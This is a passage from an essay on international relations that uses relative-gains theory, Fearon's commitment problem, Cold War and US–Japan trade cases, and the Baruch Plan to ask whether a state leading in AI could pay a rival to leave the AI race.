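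Without the bargain, either state would expect 50 − *c* from attacking, less than the 50 it already has, so there is peace. With the bargain, the leader expects (0.8 × 200) − *c* = 160 − *c* from attacking and 120 from peace, so it attacks if *c* is below 40. If war costs 10, the trailing state expects an attack that would leave it with (0.2 × 200) − 10 = 30 on average, so it rejects the bargain and keeps its 50. If war costs 60, the leader does better in peace, so the trailing state signs and gets 80.

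The trailing state has the same aims in both cases, but an observer might infer a concern for relative gains from the refusal alone, or for absolute gains from the signature alone. An essay on E-IR, a website for students of international relations, draws a similar general lesson that prospects for cooperation are bleak when states would lose little by fighting, and that cooperation becomes feasible when they would lose enough to prevent conflict.

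A payment from the leader can still rescue the bargain when war costs little, provided that military strength follows wealth. If the leader hands over 20, each side has 100, neither has a military advantage, and both are better off than they were. This no longer works if the leader's strength comes from its AI systems. When the leader would win 95% of the time however the two states divide their wealth, attacking brings it 190 − *c*. If it keeps its 120, it attacks when war costs less than 70. If it pays the trailing state 20, it attacks when war costs less than 90, and a larger payment would raise that threshold further, because the leader would have more to win back.

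Whether the AI bargain could hold therefore depends heavily on how much the leader would lose by attacking. If advanced AI let a state disable its rival's weapons and command systems before they could be used, *c* might be very small, and no division of wealth would protect the trailing state for long. If nuclear deterrence survived, *c* would include the possible loss of the leader's cities, which far outweighs anything it could seize. In that case, Fearon's doubts that an attacker could find every submarine and mobile missile are a reason to think that China could safely accept an unequal share of the wealth.

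A surviving nuclear deterrent would not protect the trailing state against every use of force. How much an attacker stands to lose depends on the scale of the attack, and a government would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over a brief power cut or a blocked port. A leader with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance" would therefore have some ways to use force at little risk, even against a nuclear-armed state. The trailing state might be safe from conquest and still have to give way in smaller disputes.

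The trailing state would also have to decide before it knew whether war would be cheap. In the two-stage example, if it put the probability of cheap war at *p*, it would expect 80 − 50*p* from signing, and would sign if *p* was below 60 per cent. If it counted defeat as a loss of 500 because it might not survive as a state, it would refuse at any probability above about 7 per cent. Two governments with the same information about AI could therefore make opposite decisions because one feared defeat much more.

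Powell (1996) gives another reason why the balance of power matters even if no war follows. In his analysis, the risk of war depends on the disparity between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. If the disparity is small, fighting would lead to much the same division, and neither state would gain enough to cover the cost. Suppose two states equally divide a disputed good worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. A leading state with a 60 per cent chance of winning expects 40 from war, less than the 50 it already has, so it accepts the division. If AI raises its chance to 95 per cent, it expects 75 and can demand at least that much. The trailing state would expect less than nothing from fighting and would have to concede, so it could lose half of what it held, or more, without a war. A payment for leaving the AI race would have to cover such concessions as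 well as the danger of attack.

### How much of a gain goes to the military

In Powell's model, the danger lies in how a partner may use its larger gain. According to the lesson on relative gains at Game Theory 101, an online course, states can spend the surplus from trade on schools, parks and health care or on military technology. In the same lesson, a state that faces an extremely unequal deal may prefer not to trade because of the long-run military consequences.

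Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, argues that such deals should be rare, because the trailing state can spend money on its defence too. If a trade agreement brings one state 100 and its rival 20, and the first state spends 5 per cent of its gain on the military, the rival can match the 5 and keep 15. The rival is then safer than the relative-gains argument suggests and better off than it would be without trade. It would have to spend its whole gain on arms only if the first state gained 400, twenty times the rival's gain. Morrow concludes that concern for relative gains should not block trade even between rivals. He bases this on a model of whether states can enforce trade agreements, which he applies to three types of goods.

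His argument also helps to interpret *k*, the sensitivity to relative gains that Grieco left unmeasured. If the partner spends a share *m* of its gain on arms and the state has to match that spending, the state profits when *V* is greater than *mW*. This is the condition from *U* = *V* − *rW*, with *m* in place of *r*. A state with no interest in its rank would therefore behave as though it cared about relative gains, with *r* equal to *m*. If *m* were 5 per cent, the *k* in Grieco's formula would be only about 0.05. This seems low for two states that may go to war, but it assumes that the state can match its rival's arms unit for unit.

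AI could undermine that assumption. Suppose an AI leader gains 1,000, pays 200 of it to the trailing state and spends 10 per cent of the remaining 800 on its military. If each unit of that spending costs the trailing state one unit to offset, it spends 80 of the payment on staying safe and is 120 better off. But if AI-guided weapons are so effective that offsetting each unit costs five, the trailing state would have to spend 400 to stay safe, which is twice the payment.

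| Payment | What remains if offsetting a unit costs 1 | If it costs 2 | If it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −80 | −350 |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | −200 |
| 400 | 340 | 280 | 100 |

Where the remainder is negative, the trailing state would have been better off if neither side had gained from AI. A large enough payment makes the remainder positive in every column, because it gives the trailing state more to spend and leaves the leader with less. At a cost of five, the payment has to reach about a third of the leader's gain. But the leader might not keep its military share at 10 per cent. If it wanted military dominance, it would spend whatever it took to stay ahead, or write the bargain so that the trailing state could not spend the money on catching up.

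Morrow's reasoning therefore supports a bargain that does not give the leader full dominance. The trailing state could promise not to train the most advanced AI systems but could still spend its payments on submarines, better-protected command centres and defences against cyberattack, which might cost much less than racing to build a comparable AI. The United States would get the slower race it wanted, and China would keep a deterrent. The United States would have to give up the prospect of a strategic monopoly, and China would have to be confident that its older weapons could still deter an attack.

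Refusing a bargain can also increase the danger. Liberman points out that states must consider how much economic conflict worsens potential threats. A trailing state that rejected a generous offer and kept racing might confirm the leader's suspicions and face a larger military effort than if it had signed. Snidal's formula and the example of matched spending both omit this effect, since in them the partner's hostility stays the same whatever the state decides.

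### The 1993 exchange

Grieco answered Snidal and Powell in their 1993 exchange, four years before Morrow's article. The three-state example shows why his objection to Snidal's assumptions matters. In it, a state can offset a loss against one rival with a gain over another, but this doesn't help if the rival that gained is the one preparing to attack. Snidal responded with another proof, meant to show that relative gains still matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco objected to. Snidal's position is strongest on ordinary economic diplomacy, where a government deals with dozens of partners and few of them threaten its survival.

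Grieco was less critical of Powell, whose model he called constructive, but he thought it ignored other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. This objection is serious for the AI bargain because, even if nuclear weapons ruled out war, a trailing state that depended on the leader for its income could still lose bargaining power and rank. In his reply, Powell discussed the value of alternative assumptions about what states want and the constraints they face. His own approach has the advantage of predicting when concern for relative gains will rise or fall, whereas a modeller who assumes that states care about relative gains has to decide in advance how much they care. Both Powell and Snidal presented their work as contributing to a theory that draws on realism and neoliberalism.

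Snidal had also asked a question that realists found awkward. If an unequal division is the problem, why don't the two states divide the gains differently? Grieco answered that states can and sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to expect them to settle the matter by bargaining "as a matter of course". Fearon considers this a mere assertion, since it does not explain when the gains cannot be divided in a way both states accept. Snidal's argument is stronger for most trade agreements, because negotiators can adjust a tariff or add a payment. Military dominance is harder to divide, because a leader that shares enough of it to reassure its rival is no longer dominant.

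### The commitment problem

Fearon treats concern about relative gains as a commitment problem. He argues that this concern blocks a mutually profitable agreement only if the states cannot commit not to use their relative gains to extract more later, and also cannot divide the gains in a way that leaves their bargaining power unchanged. If they can do either, a state can safely accept a smaller gain. Fearon also mentions, only as a possibility in principle, that very risk-averse states unsure how the gains will turn out might refuse every division.

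This makes the relative-gains problem a case of the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to no deal, but one side will later be able and willing to break it. That side may be sincere when it promises to comply, but nothing it says now can remove its later reason to cheat.

A numerical example shows how a bargain can fail in this way when neither side cares about the other's gains. Two states share a benefit of 100 a year for twenty years, or 2,000 in all. Either can go to war for all of it, which would cost each state 10. Today each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth (0.5 × 2,000) − 10 = 990 to each. An equal division would give each 1,000, so both prefer it to war.

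Now suppose the trailing state's chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent next year. War over the remaining nineteen years will then be worth only (0.1 × 1,900) − 10 = 180 to it, so the leader could cut the trailing state's share from 50 a year to less than 10 without making war the better choice. If the trailing state expects the leader to do this, waiting is worth at most 280 to it, which is all of this year's 100 plus the later 180. Fighting now is worth 990, so it fights, and the two states together lose 20 that they could have kept.

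If the trailing state's chance fell by only two points, to 48 per cent, fighting next year would be worth 902. The leader would have the 88 it needed to hand over this year to keep the peace. A leader can sometimes compensate its rival for a slow decline, but a sudden collapse may create a loss larger than anything the leader can hand over in time. This is one reason the speed of AI progress matters to the bargain. If AI produced dominance over thirty years, the two sides could adjust the terms as they went, but if it did so in one year, the trailing state would have to accept the whole risk at once.

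The leader could in principle pay a very large sum before its lead grew. But in the AI bargain, much of the money is supposed to come from systems that do not yet exist, so most payments would fall due after the trailing state had lost its leverage. Mathematical models of buying a rival out of an AI race show how this can make the arrangement collapse from its final stage backward. A completely dominant leader might also be able to take back what it had already paid.

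In 1995 Fearon used commitment problems to help explain why wars happen. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to it. He gave three reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to exaggerate it, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement, or the thing they dispute may be impossible to divide. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this view of war as a failure of bargaining has displaced the older picture of states seeking victory and now appears in the field's widely used textbooks.

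Powell extended the argument in 2006, holding that a dispute over something indivisible is also a commitment problem. Two states that cannot divide a city could draw lots for it, which would give each the same chance as an evenly matched war without the destruction, but the loser might not hand it over. He also argued that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different routes to war, including a declining state's attack on a rising one and a quarrel over territory that would make its owner stronger. The AI offer resembles the quarrel over territory because the trailing state's place in the race, which the leader wants to buy, is also a source of future power, so selling it would bring about the decline that the trailing state had reason to fear.

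Repeated dealing doesn't solve this kind of problem, because it relies on answering cheating with cheating, a strategy known as Tit-for-Tat. Fearon observes that when an agreement shifts bargaining power, retaliation may no longer work by the time it is needed. In his example of civil wars, a government and a rebel army may both prefer a constitution that shares power, but whichever faction gains control could crush the other with a single betrayal. The factions may therefore fight on for years. The trailing state in an AI bargain would be in much the same position as a rebel army asked to disarm first. To make the agreement self-enforcing, the trailing state would need to keep something it could still use against the leading state if that state cheated, such as a secure nuclear force or control over part of the chip supply.

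### Holding out for better terms

Two states can fail to reach a deal that both would keep because they cannot agree on its terms, a difficulty Fearon calls the bargaining problem. In the early Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both spent heavily on an arms race and could expect to deal with each other for decades, which by the usual neoliberal reasoning are good conditions for cooperation. Yet the Eisenhower administration showed little interest in serious arms control. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concludes that most American officials preferred an unrestrained race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached.

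Fearon instead reads the episode as one in which Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were holding out for a better settlement later, as each side does in a war of attrition. They thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire first. In June 1955 Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States its "maximum bargaining power".

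A state leading in AI could reason as Dulles did. If it expected its lead to grow, it might see no point in paying a rival a high price to withdraw now when it could pay less in two years. The trailing state might also hold out, hoping that a breakthrough or successful espionage would let it demand more. Both could prefer a deal to an endless race and still keep racing. The danger of a catastrophe would make delay worse for both, but it would speed up agreement only if both believed in the danger and neither thought the other was more frightened.

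Fearon finds that negotiations among several states can move faster, because a state that holds out risks being left behind by a deal among the others. During the talks on the Single European Act, which led to the European Community's single market, France and Germany could credibly threaten to form a free trade area without Britain. An AI leader could put similar pressure on middle powers by offering early partners better terms than latecomers. This threat would have little effect on China, because an agreement that left out the main rival would not end the race.

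## Evidence from trade and technology negotiations between states

Many of the best-known studies of how governments respond to a partner's gains look at bargaining between the United States and its allies over goods such as telephone exchanges, fighter aircraft and television sets. Others examine rivals that kept trading as their relations worsened.

### The Tokyo Round codes

The Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979, took place under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most trade outside the communist countries. Earlier rounds had mainly cut customs duties. This one also tackled non-tariff barriers, the other rules and practices that keep foreign goods out, many of which governments had treated as domestic matters. Grey's *The GATT "Codes" on "Non-Tariff Measures"* reviews the resulting codes on technical standards, import licences,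 the valuation of goods at customs, government purchasing and subsidies. The purchasing code, for example, obliged ministries to consider foreign bids for certain contracts on the same terms as domestic ones.

In *Cooperation among Nations*, Grieco asks why the United States and the European Community cooperated better over some codes than others. The partners, treaty and years were the same across the codes, and both sides expected to keep trading indefinitely. If fear of cheating were the main obstacle to cooperation, as neoliberals held, these conditions should have helped cooperation on all the codes about equally.

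In Grieco's account, the European Community had little difficulty with the codes on customs valuation, import licences and dumping (selling goods abroad for less than at home). It resisted American efforts to extend the codes on government purchasing and technical standards. The purchasing code left out most telephone, power and transport equipment, which Europe's state-owned companies bought largely from national suppliers. American manufacturers were strong in several of these fields, so opening them seemed likely to bring American firms more new business than European ones. On standards, the United States wanted more access to the European bodies that wrote the rules. Grieco attributes the Community's resistance to fear that the United States would gain disproportionately.

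Domestic politics could have produced the same pattern. Suppose opening public contracts in one industry would save European governments 40 in lower prices, cost European suppliers 30 in lost business and earn American firms 60. The Community would gain 10 overall and the United States 60. By Grieco's formula, the Community refuses if its *k* is above 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. But a Community that ignored American gains would also refuse if it counted suppliers' losses one and a half times as heavily as taxpayers' savings, since 40 − (1.5 × 30) = −5. Governments often favour suppliers, because a firm that may lose a large contract lobbies harder than millions of taxpayers who would each save a little.

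The standard economic model of this second explanation, by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, has each government in trade talks weigh its citizens' welfare against contributions from organised industries. The governments in the model have no interest in their rank or security. *Trade Barriers As Bargaining Outcomes*, by Gawande and Li, tests a prediction of the model on barriers between the United States and two partners, Japan and the European Union, in the 1990s. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need a code that the Community refused because American producers gained more, even though European producers also gained. Knowing officials' private reasons would also help, although officials have an incentive to present a lobby's interest as the national one.

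Even if Grieco is right about the motive, the Community was probably not acting out of fear for its survival. Most of its members were military allies of the United States and relied on it for protection against the Soviet Union, which by Grieco's own reasoning should have made *k* low. Liberman argues that earlier studies of relative gains drew exaggerated conclusions because they failed to separate policies meant to protect a country's security from policies meant to protect its prosperity. The Community's resistance over telephones and power stations is better evidence about policies meant to protect prosperity. It suggests that governments dislike depending on a friend's technology, which matters for how allies of an AI leader might respond to an offer, but it is weak evidence of how a rival would respond to military dominance.

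### The United States and Japan

In the late 1980s many Americans came to see Japan, an ally that depended on the United States for its defence, as their country's main economic competitor. The Soviet threat was also receding, which weakened the usual reason for indulging an ally. In May 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote that the reasons for collaborating with allies on defence technology had become somewhat weaker. In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno examined how this change affected American policy by comparing three industries in which the Japanese government was helping its firms to catch up: aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

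The aircraft case was the FSX, a fighter that the United States and Japan agreed in November 1988 to develop together from the American F-16. According to *U.S. Japan FSX Codevelopment*, from Congress's General Accounting Office, developing and producing 130 of the aircraft would cost Japan about twice as much as buying F-16s ready-made. Critics thought Japan was paying more in order to build a commercial aviation industry. *FSX Could Start Shifting Aircraft Industry to Japan*, in the Los Angeles Times, argued that this was Tokyo's main interest, and that Tokyo would build the industry with technology American taxpayers had paid for.

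American officials were divided. The Pentagon welcomed a project that would tie the two countries' forces together, and GAO's *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment Program* (1989) reported to Congress that the Defense and State Departments had negotiated it without consulting the Commerce Department. After George H. W. Bush became president in 1989, his administration reopened the agreement, obtained firmer guarantees that American firms would get about 40 per cent of the work, and limited the software that Japan would receive. *The FSX Deal*, in the Los Angeles Times, called the new terms better than the old but noted that they did not satisfy critics who feared that American exporters would lose their near-monopoly. Congress passed conditions on the deal, Bush vetoed them, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

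It is hard to say whether Congress was concerned with relative or absolute gains. Suppose ready-made F-16s would have cost Japan 100, all paid to American firms, while the joint programme would cost 200, with American firms doing 40 per cent of the work and earning 80. Japanese firms would earn the other 120 and gain experience of building an advanced fighter. American firms would earn 20 less than from selling F-16s, but 80 more than if Japan built its own fighter, as many in its defence industry had wanted. A member of Congress who thought that Japan would otherwise have bought F-16s could therefore oppose the deal without considering Japan's gains.

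Japan could have bought fighters for half the price, but it chose to pay more for the ability to make them. Tokyo may have expected to recover the extra cost later by using the experience in civil aviation, in which case it was pursuing a long-run absolute gain. Either way, a government that would pay double to take part in production might not be content to live on a share of what another country's AI systems produced.

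In the satellite dispute, by contrast, Japan was keeping American products out. Its public bodies had been buying from Japanese manufacturers to build up a domestic space industry, although American firms were well ahead. In 1989 Washington cited the practice under "Super 301", a provision of the 1988 trade act that allowed it to threaten sanctions over unfair trade. The two governments settled in June 1990 without sanctions, and Japan agreed to open its satellite purchases to foreign bidders, except for research and development satellites (Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema, 1999, *Legal Implications on Satellite Procurement and Trade Issues*).

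Mastanduno sees concern for relative gains in American pressure on Japan to open its satellite market, because the opening made it harder for Japan to build up a competing industry. But it also let American firms sell more satellites, which any exporting country would want. Japan's behaviour is easier to interpret as concern for relative gains. For years it went without cheaper and better foreign satellites in order to develop its own, and it changed course only when the United States threatened its other exports. Even so, Japan may simply have judged that its own industry would pay off in the end.

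High-definition television caused the most alarm in Washington but led to the least action. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, had developed a system with a much sharper picture, and American manufacturers had already lost most of their home television market. Supporters of a government programme said far more than television was at stake because the new sets would use large numbers of advanced chips and displays. The policy analyst Rhonda Crane compared the links between advanced television and other industries to a food chain, and warned that a bad choice of system could harm the economy and national security. Congress considered seven bills on the subject, but the Bush administration declined to support a large programme.

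The warnings turned out to be wrong about the technology. Japan's system was analogue, and in 1990 an American company proposed an all-digital system that made it look out of date. Cynthia Beltz of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation, argues that governments can plan around the number of foreign tanks but not around consumers' taste for products that do not yet exist. A state that tries to protect its relative position in technology must guess which technologies will matter and who will profit from them. Well-informed people guessed badly in 1989, and an American programme on the scale they wanted might have backed the wrong system.

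Mastanduno concludes that concern for relative gains was present in all three debates. It influenced policy most on satellites and to some extent on the fighter. On television, officials who believed that governments should not pick industries to support made the final decision. His study therefore shows that relative gains can matter to a state facing no military threat from its partner, and that a state's response depends on which officials control the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a state acts as a single agent with one *k*. An American offer to China would also pass through departments and a Congress that disagree about what the United States should give up.

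### Power and the choice of bargain

Krasner argues in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states negotiating over international communications mostly disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which one state can gain more only if another gains less. Fearon later called this kind of disagreement over terms the bargaining problem. Neoliberals had concentrated on market failure, in which states miss a mutually beneficial deal through mistrust or lack of information.

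Suppose two states need a common technical standard. If both adopt A's standard, A gains 3 and B gains 2. If both adopt B's, the gains are reversed, and if they adopt different standards, neither gains anything. After they agree, neither has a reason to cheat, because it would lose its own gain by leaving the common standard. Monitoring and reputation therefore add little. If A is powerful enough to build its network first, B can only choose between 2 and nothing, so it adopts A's standard and both gain, though A gains more. Power may also let a state decide who takes part in the talks, or back its preferred standard with a threat on another issue.

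Krasner compares four areas of communications. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and power was very uneven. Some governments wanted a right to refuse foreign broadcasts or pictures of their territory. States with strong transmitters or satellites could go ahead without permission, and no general set of rules emerged. In the other two areas, the radio spectrum and telecommunications, no state could get what it wanted alone. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and an international telephone call needs equipment at both ends. States created rules for both areas, and these changed as the distribution of power changed.

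The comparison covers only four areas, and judging a state's power by whether it got its way could make the reasoning circular. But the difference between the cases does not depend on fine judgements about power. A weak state could interfere with a strong state's radio signals but could do little about a satellite overhead. Poorer countries used their position in the spectrum talks to demand that some frequencies and satellite orbits be reserved for them, and richer countries eventually made concessions.

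Krasner's weaker states often accepted the smaller share of a joint gain, which seems to count against Waltz's prediction that they would refuse. In the example above, B would refuse A's standard under Grieco's formula only if its *k* were above 2. However, accepting 2 out of 5 did not leave B open to attack. Krasner's evidence bears more directly on whether an AI leader would make an offer at all. A leader that could reach military dominance whatever its rival did would be like the states with satellites, and would have little reason to share its wealth. But it would have to bargain if the rival could still spoil the result, for example by sabotaging data centres or by racing in a way that endangered both. The trailing state's share would then depend largely on how much damage it could do.

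### Alliances and trade flows

Case studies are better at showing states' motives than at showing how common those motives are. Statistical studies use data from many countries or years to test whether politics affects how much states trade. Most use a gravity model, which predicts that trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. Researchers then add political conditions, such as an alliance, to see whether these explain the remaining variation in trade.

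In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield, like Powell and Morrow, consider that a trading partner may spend its gains on arms. Suppose trade is worth 10 to a country, and its partner spends 1 of its own gains on arms. If the partner is a reliable ally, those arms help to defend the country, so the trade is worth 10 + 1 = 11. If the partner is an enemy, the trade is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If there is an even chance that an ally will have changed sides by the time the arms matter, the trade is worth 10 on average. Gowa and Mansfield therefore expected allies to trade more freely with each other, and expected the effect to be stronger in a bipolar system, where two powers dominate and their allies have few other powers to join.

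"Power Politics and International Trade" (Gowa and Mansfield, 1993) examines trade between major powers over an 80-year period beginning in 1905. Alliances had a large and statistically significant effect on trade, and the effect was stronger in the bipolar years after 1945 than in the multipolar years before. The result fits the idea that governments think about what a partner will do with its gains, but it does not show that states refused trade because a rival would gain more. A country that refuses to trade because its enemy would spend the gains on arms would object just as much if it gained ten times what the enemy did.

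Trade with the enemy is still worth 9 in the example, so a government guided by this calculation alone would discourage such trade only slightly. A large difference between trade with allies and trade with others therefore suggests that the difference had other causes too. Several other conditions during the Cold War could have contributed. The communist countries planned their economies to depend little on the West, and the Western allies jointly restricted exports of militarily useful goods to them. The main American allies also belonged to GATT and had received American aid. Because there was only one bipolar period, statistics cannot easily separate the effect of bipolarity from the other distinctive features of those decades.

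Later research supports parts of the finding. In 2004 Gowa and Mansfield reported that alliances matter most for trade in goods that are cheaper to make on a large scale, such as many industrial products. A firm that builds a big factory to serve a foreign market stands to lose heavily if that market closes for political reasons, and an alliance makes this less likely. Andrew Long found in 2003 that states trade more with each other when they have a defence pact, in which they promise to fight for each other, but not when they have a looser alliance. Both results suggest that expectations about the future affect trade, though these may be the expectations of firms rather than governments.

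Morrow, Siverson and Tabares (1998) studied major powers from 1907 to 1990 in *The Political Determinants of International Trade*. They found that states with similar interests trade more, as do pairs of democracies, and that the evidence for both claims was better than the evidence that an alliance by itself reliably raises trade. Allies tend to have similar interests, and many allies after 1945 were democracies, so an alliance may partly indicate a generally friendly relationship. A government in such a relationship has less reason to restrict trade, but its firms also find it easier to do business.

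Recent studies use broader measures of political relations than formal alliances. Fan and Wo (2025) estimate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in geopolitical alignment between two countries raises their trade by 20 per cent over ten years, and that worsening relations reduced global trade by 7 percentage points between 1995 and 2020. Cevik (2023), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, finds a smaller role for politics. The geopolitical effect matters less than income or distance, and it shrinks considerably once he removes extreme outliers from the sample.

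The two sets of results are compatible if politics has a modest effect on trade between most pairs of countries and a strong effect on a few. Dropping extreme cases is sensible for estimating how politics affects trade in general. It is less helpful for judging a bargain between the United States and China, whose relationship may come to resemble the extreme cases more than the average.

None of these studies measures how a government responds when its partner gains more, which is the question in the debate over relative gains. Trade statistics record what crosses a border, not how much each side benefits. Firms may also cut trade with a hostile country because they fear war or sanctions, even if no government has considered its relative position. The statistics are better evidence that hostility makes trade less likely than that concern about relative gains is the reason.

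### Trade with feared rivals

If governments gave great weight to relative gains, they should be most reluctant to trade with the states they fear. Liberman tests this on Britain and Germany before the First World War, and the United States and Japan before the Second World War. He finds that relative economic gains mattered little in either case, and attributes this to multipolarity, since a rival that one great power cuts off can often trade with another.

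German industry grew faster than British industry for decades and overtook it in steel, and from the late 1890s Germany built a battle fleet that British leaders regarded as a threat to their country's survival. Joseph Chamberlain began a campaign for protective tariffs in 1903, but the Liberals, who supported free trade, won the 1906 election decisively. The British government responded to the German fleet by building more and better battleships, and it kept trading with Germany. This is close to what we would expect from Morrow's argument, since a state that can afford to match its rival's arms doesn't need to stop the trade that helps pay for them.

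Domestic interests may again have played a part. British voters wanted cheap food, and exporters and bankers depended on open markets, so Britain had reasons for free trade whether or not Germany was a rival. Fear of Germany did not override these reasons, even though Germany was a serious military threat. But this does not prove that ministers thought Germany's gains were harmless.

The United States supplied Japan with much of its oil and scrap metal during the 1930s, while Japan was conquering parts of China. Lehmann (2009) finds a strategic reason for the oil trade. By the late 1920s the United States had become Japan's largest and most stable supplier, in part to make Japan less likely to realign itself with Britain, and it went on supplying oil and other vital goods. On this account, American officials sold oil to a potential enemy out of concern for power, because they worried about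 what Britain, another potential rival, might do if they refused.

The trade also gave Washington exports it could withhold. It restricted sales of aviation fuel and the best scrap metal to Japan in 1940, and in July 1941 it froze Japanese assets, which in practice cut off American oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. These events give some support to Liberman's warning that economic conflict can make a threat worse. They also show how a supplier that has been reliable for years can exploit the kind of dependence that yearly payments from an AI leader would create.

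Both of Liberman's pairs of states ended up at war, so one could fairly criticise the governments for not worrying more about relative gains. That criticism doesn't affect his claim about what they did, but the cases are a poor guide to what governments that have studied them would do now.

States have even traded with enemies during wars. *Trade in War* describes how Britain balanced its security against its economic interests in the First World War. It argues that governments allow trade in goods that an enemy could not turn into military strength until the war had been decided, and forbid trade in goods that would help it sooner. The time a rival needs to convert a gain into military strength therefore seems to matter as much as the size of the gain. Steel and cloth took a long time to add to military strength, but an AI model that could both run a business and search for weaknesses in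 an enemy's computer networks might do so very quickly.

Japan's trade with China after the Cold War poses a different problem for neorealists. By the mid-1990s Japan was China's largest trading partner apart from Hong Kong and its largest source of foreign aid, although China was a large neighbour and a potential military rival. Japan was more guarded with firms from friendly countries in North America and Western Europe. A government that ranked its partners by military danger would have been more guarded with China. Japan's behaviour fits a concern for technology and jobs, because its most advanced competitors were then in friendly countries rather than in China.

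### How much these bargains changed

In these peacetime cases, relative power shifted slowly and by small amounts. Suppose a trade agreement added half a percentage point more to a rival's annual growth than to one's own, a large effect for a single agreement. After ten years the rival's economy would have gained about 5 per cent relative to one's own. If both states kept spending the same share of income on their armed forces, the rival's military budget would also have gained about 5 per cent. The other state would have had ten years to notice and could afford to respond.

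These bargains were also fairly easy to change. The Bush administration reopened the FSX agreement within months of taking office. Governments revised and extended the code on public purchasing in the 1990s, and any of them could have brought back a tariff if a partner had pulled too far ahead. A trailing state would find it harder to restart an AI programme it had given up.

The refusals in this record may therefore be better evidence than the acceptances of how states would respond to a rival's dominance. If the European Community resisted an American advantage in telephone equipment, and part of Congress resisted a Japanese advantage in aircraft, one would expect states to resist a lasting military advantage more strongly. Britain traded with Germany, and weaker states accepted a stronger one's technical standards, but this gives little reason to think that they would also have accepted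 dominance.

But nobody in these negotiations offered much to the states that refused in order to change their minds. The United States did not offer Europe a large yearly payment in return for open telephone contracts, and Japan did not offer to compensate Boeing for future competition. States have come closer to making such offers to governments that were considering nuclear weapons.

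## Past offers of wealth or technology to states asked to stay weaker

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission. His speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an international authority that would run every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium mining, and license the rest. Other states would gain research reactors, radioactive materials for science and medicine, and eventually some atomic power, but no payments. In return they would forgo bombs and open their territory to the authority's inspectors. If a state cheated, no great power could use its United Nations veto to block the punishment.

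If the plan worked, nobody would have the bomb in the end, but the United States would stay ahead until then. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls and penalties were working, and its engineers would still know how to build more. Baruch thought another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch. If the arrangement collapsed in its fifth year, the Americans could probably resume production fairly quickly, while a Soviet Union that had kept its word would be several years behind. Baruch argued that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". He meant the United States, but Soviet leaders could have said the same about giving up their chance to build one.

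Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal that would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a report by Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says Moscow demanded that Washington disarm before any authority existed, knowing the Americans would refuse. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, Washington feared Soviet troops in Europe and would not give up the bomb without adequate controls, while Moscow insisted on keeping its veto. The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. They went no further, because Moscow could veto them in the Security Council.

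The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for maintaining the American atomic monopoly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Soviet refusal to this perception and conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. But Joseph Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he might have rejected fairer terms too. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a call for permanent international inspection within the Security Council, where he kept the Soviet veto. The Wilson Center does not take this as proof that he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given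 up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

American support was not firm either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, find that backing for radical schemes of this kind can be broad but also "tenuous and cynical". The secretary of state, James Byrnes, saw the bomb as a trump card in his meetings with the Soviet leaders. General Leslie Groves, who had led the project to build it, thought the Soviet Union would need another ten or twenty years to make one, but it tested its first in August 1949. If Washington had offered Moscow compensation in 1946 for not building a bomb, Groves's estimate would have led it to offer far too little. A state leading in AI could likewise underestimate how soon its rival would catch up.

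### The Marshall Plan offer to Moscow

On 5 June 1947, a year after Baruch's speech, Byrnes's successor, George Marshall, said that the United States was ready to help pay for Europe's recovery from the war. He named no sum and did not exclude the Soviet Union, which needed capital. German forces had wrecked much of Soviet industry, and in January 1945 Molotov had asked Washington for a $6 billion loan.

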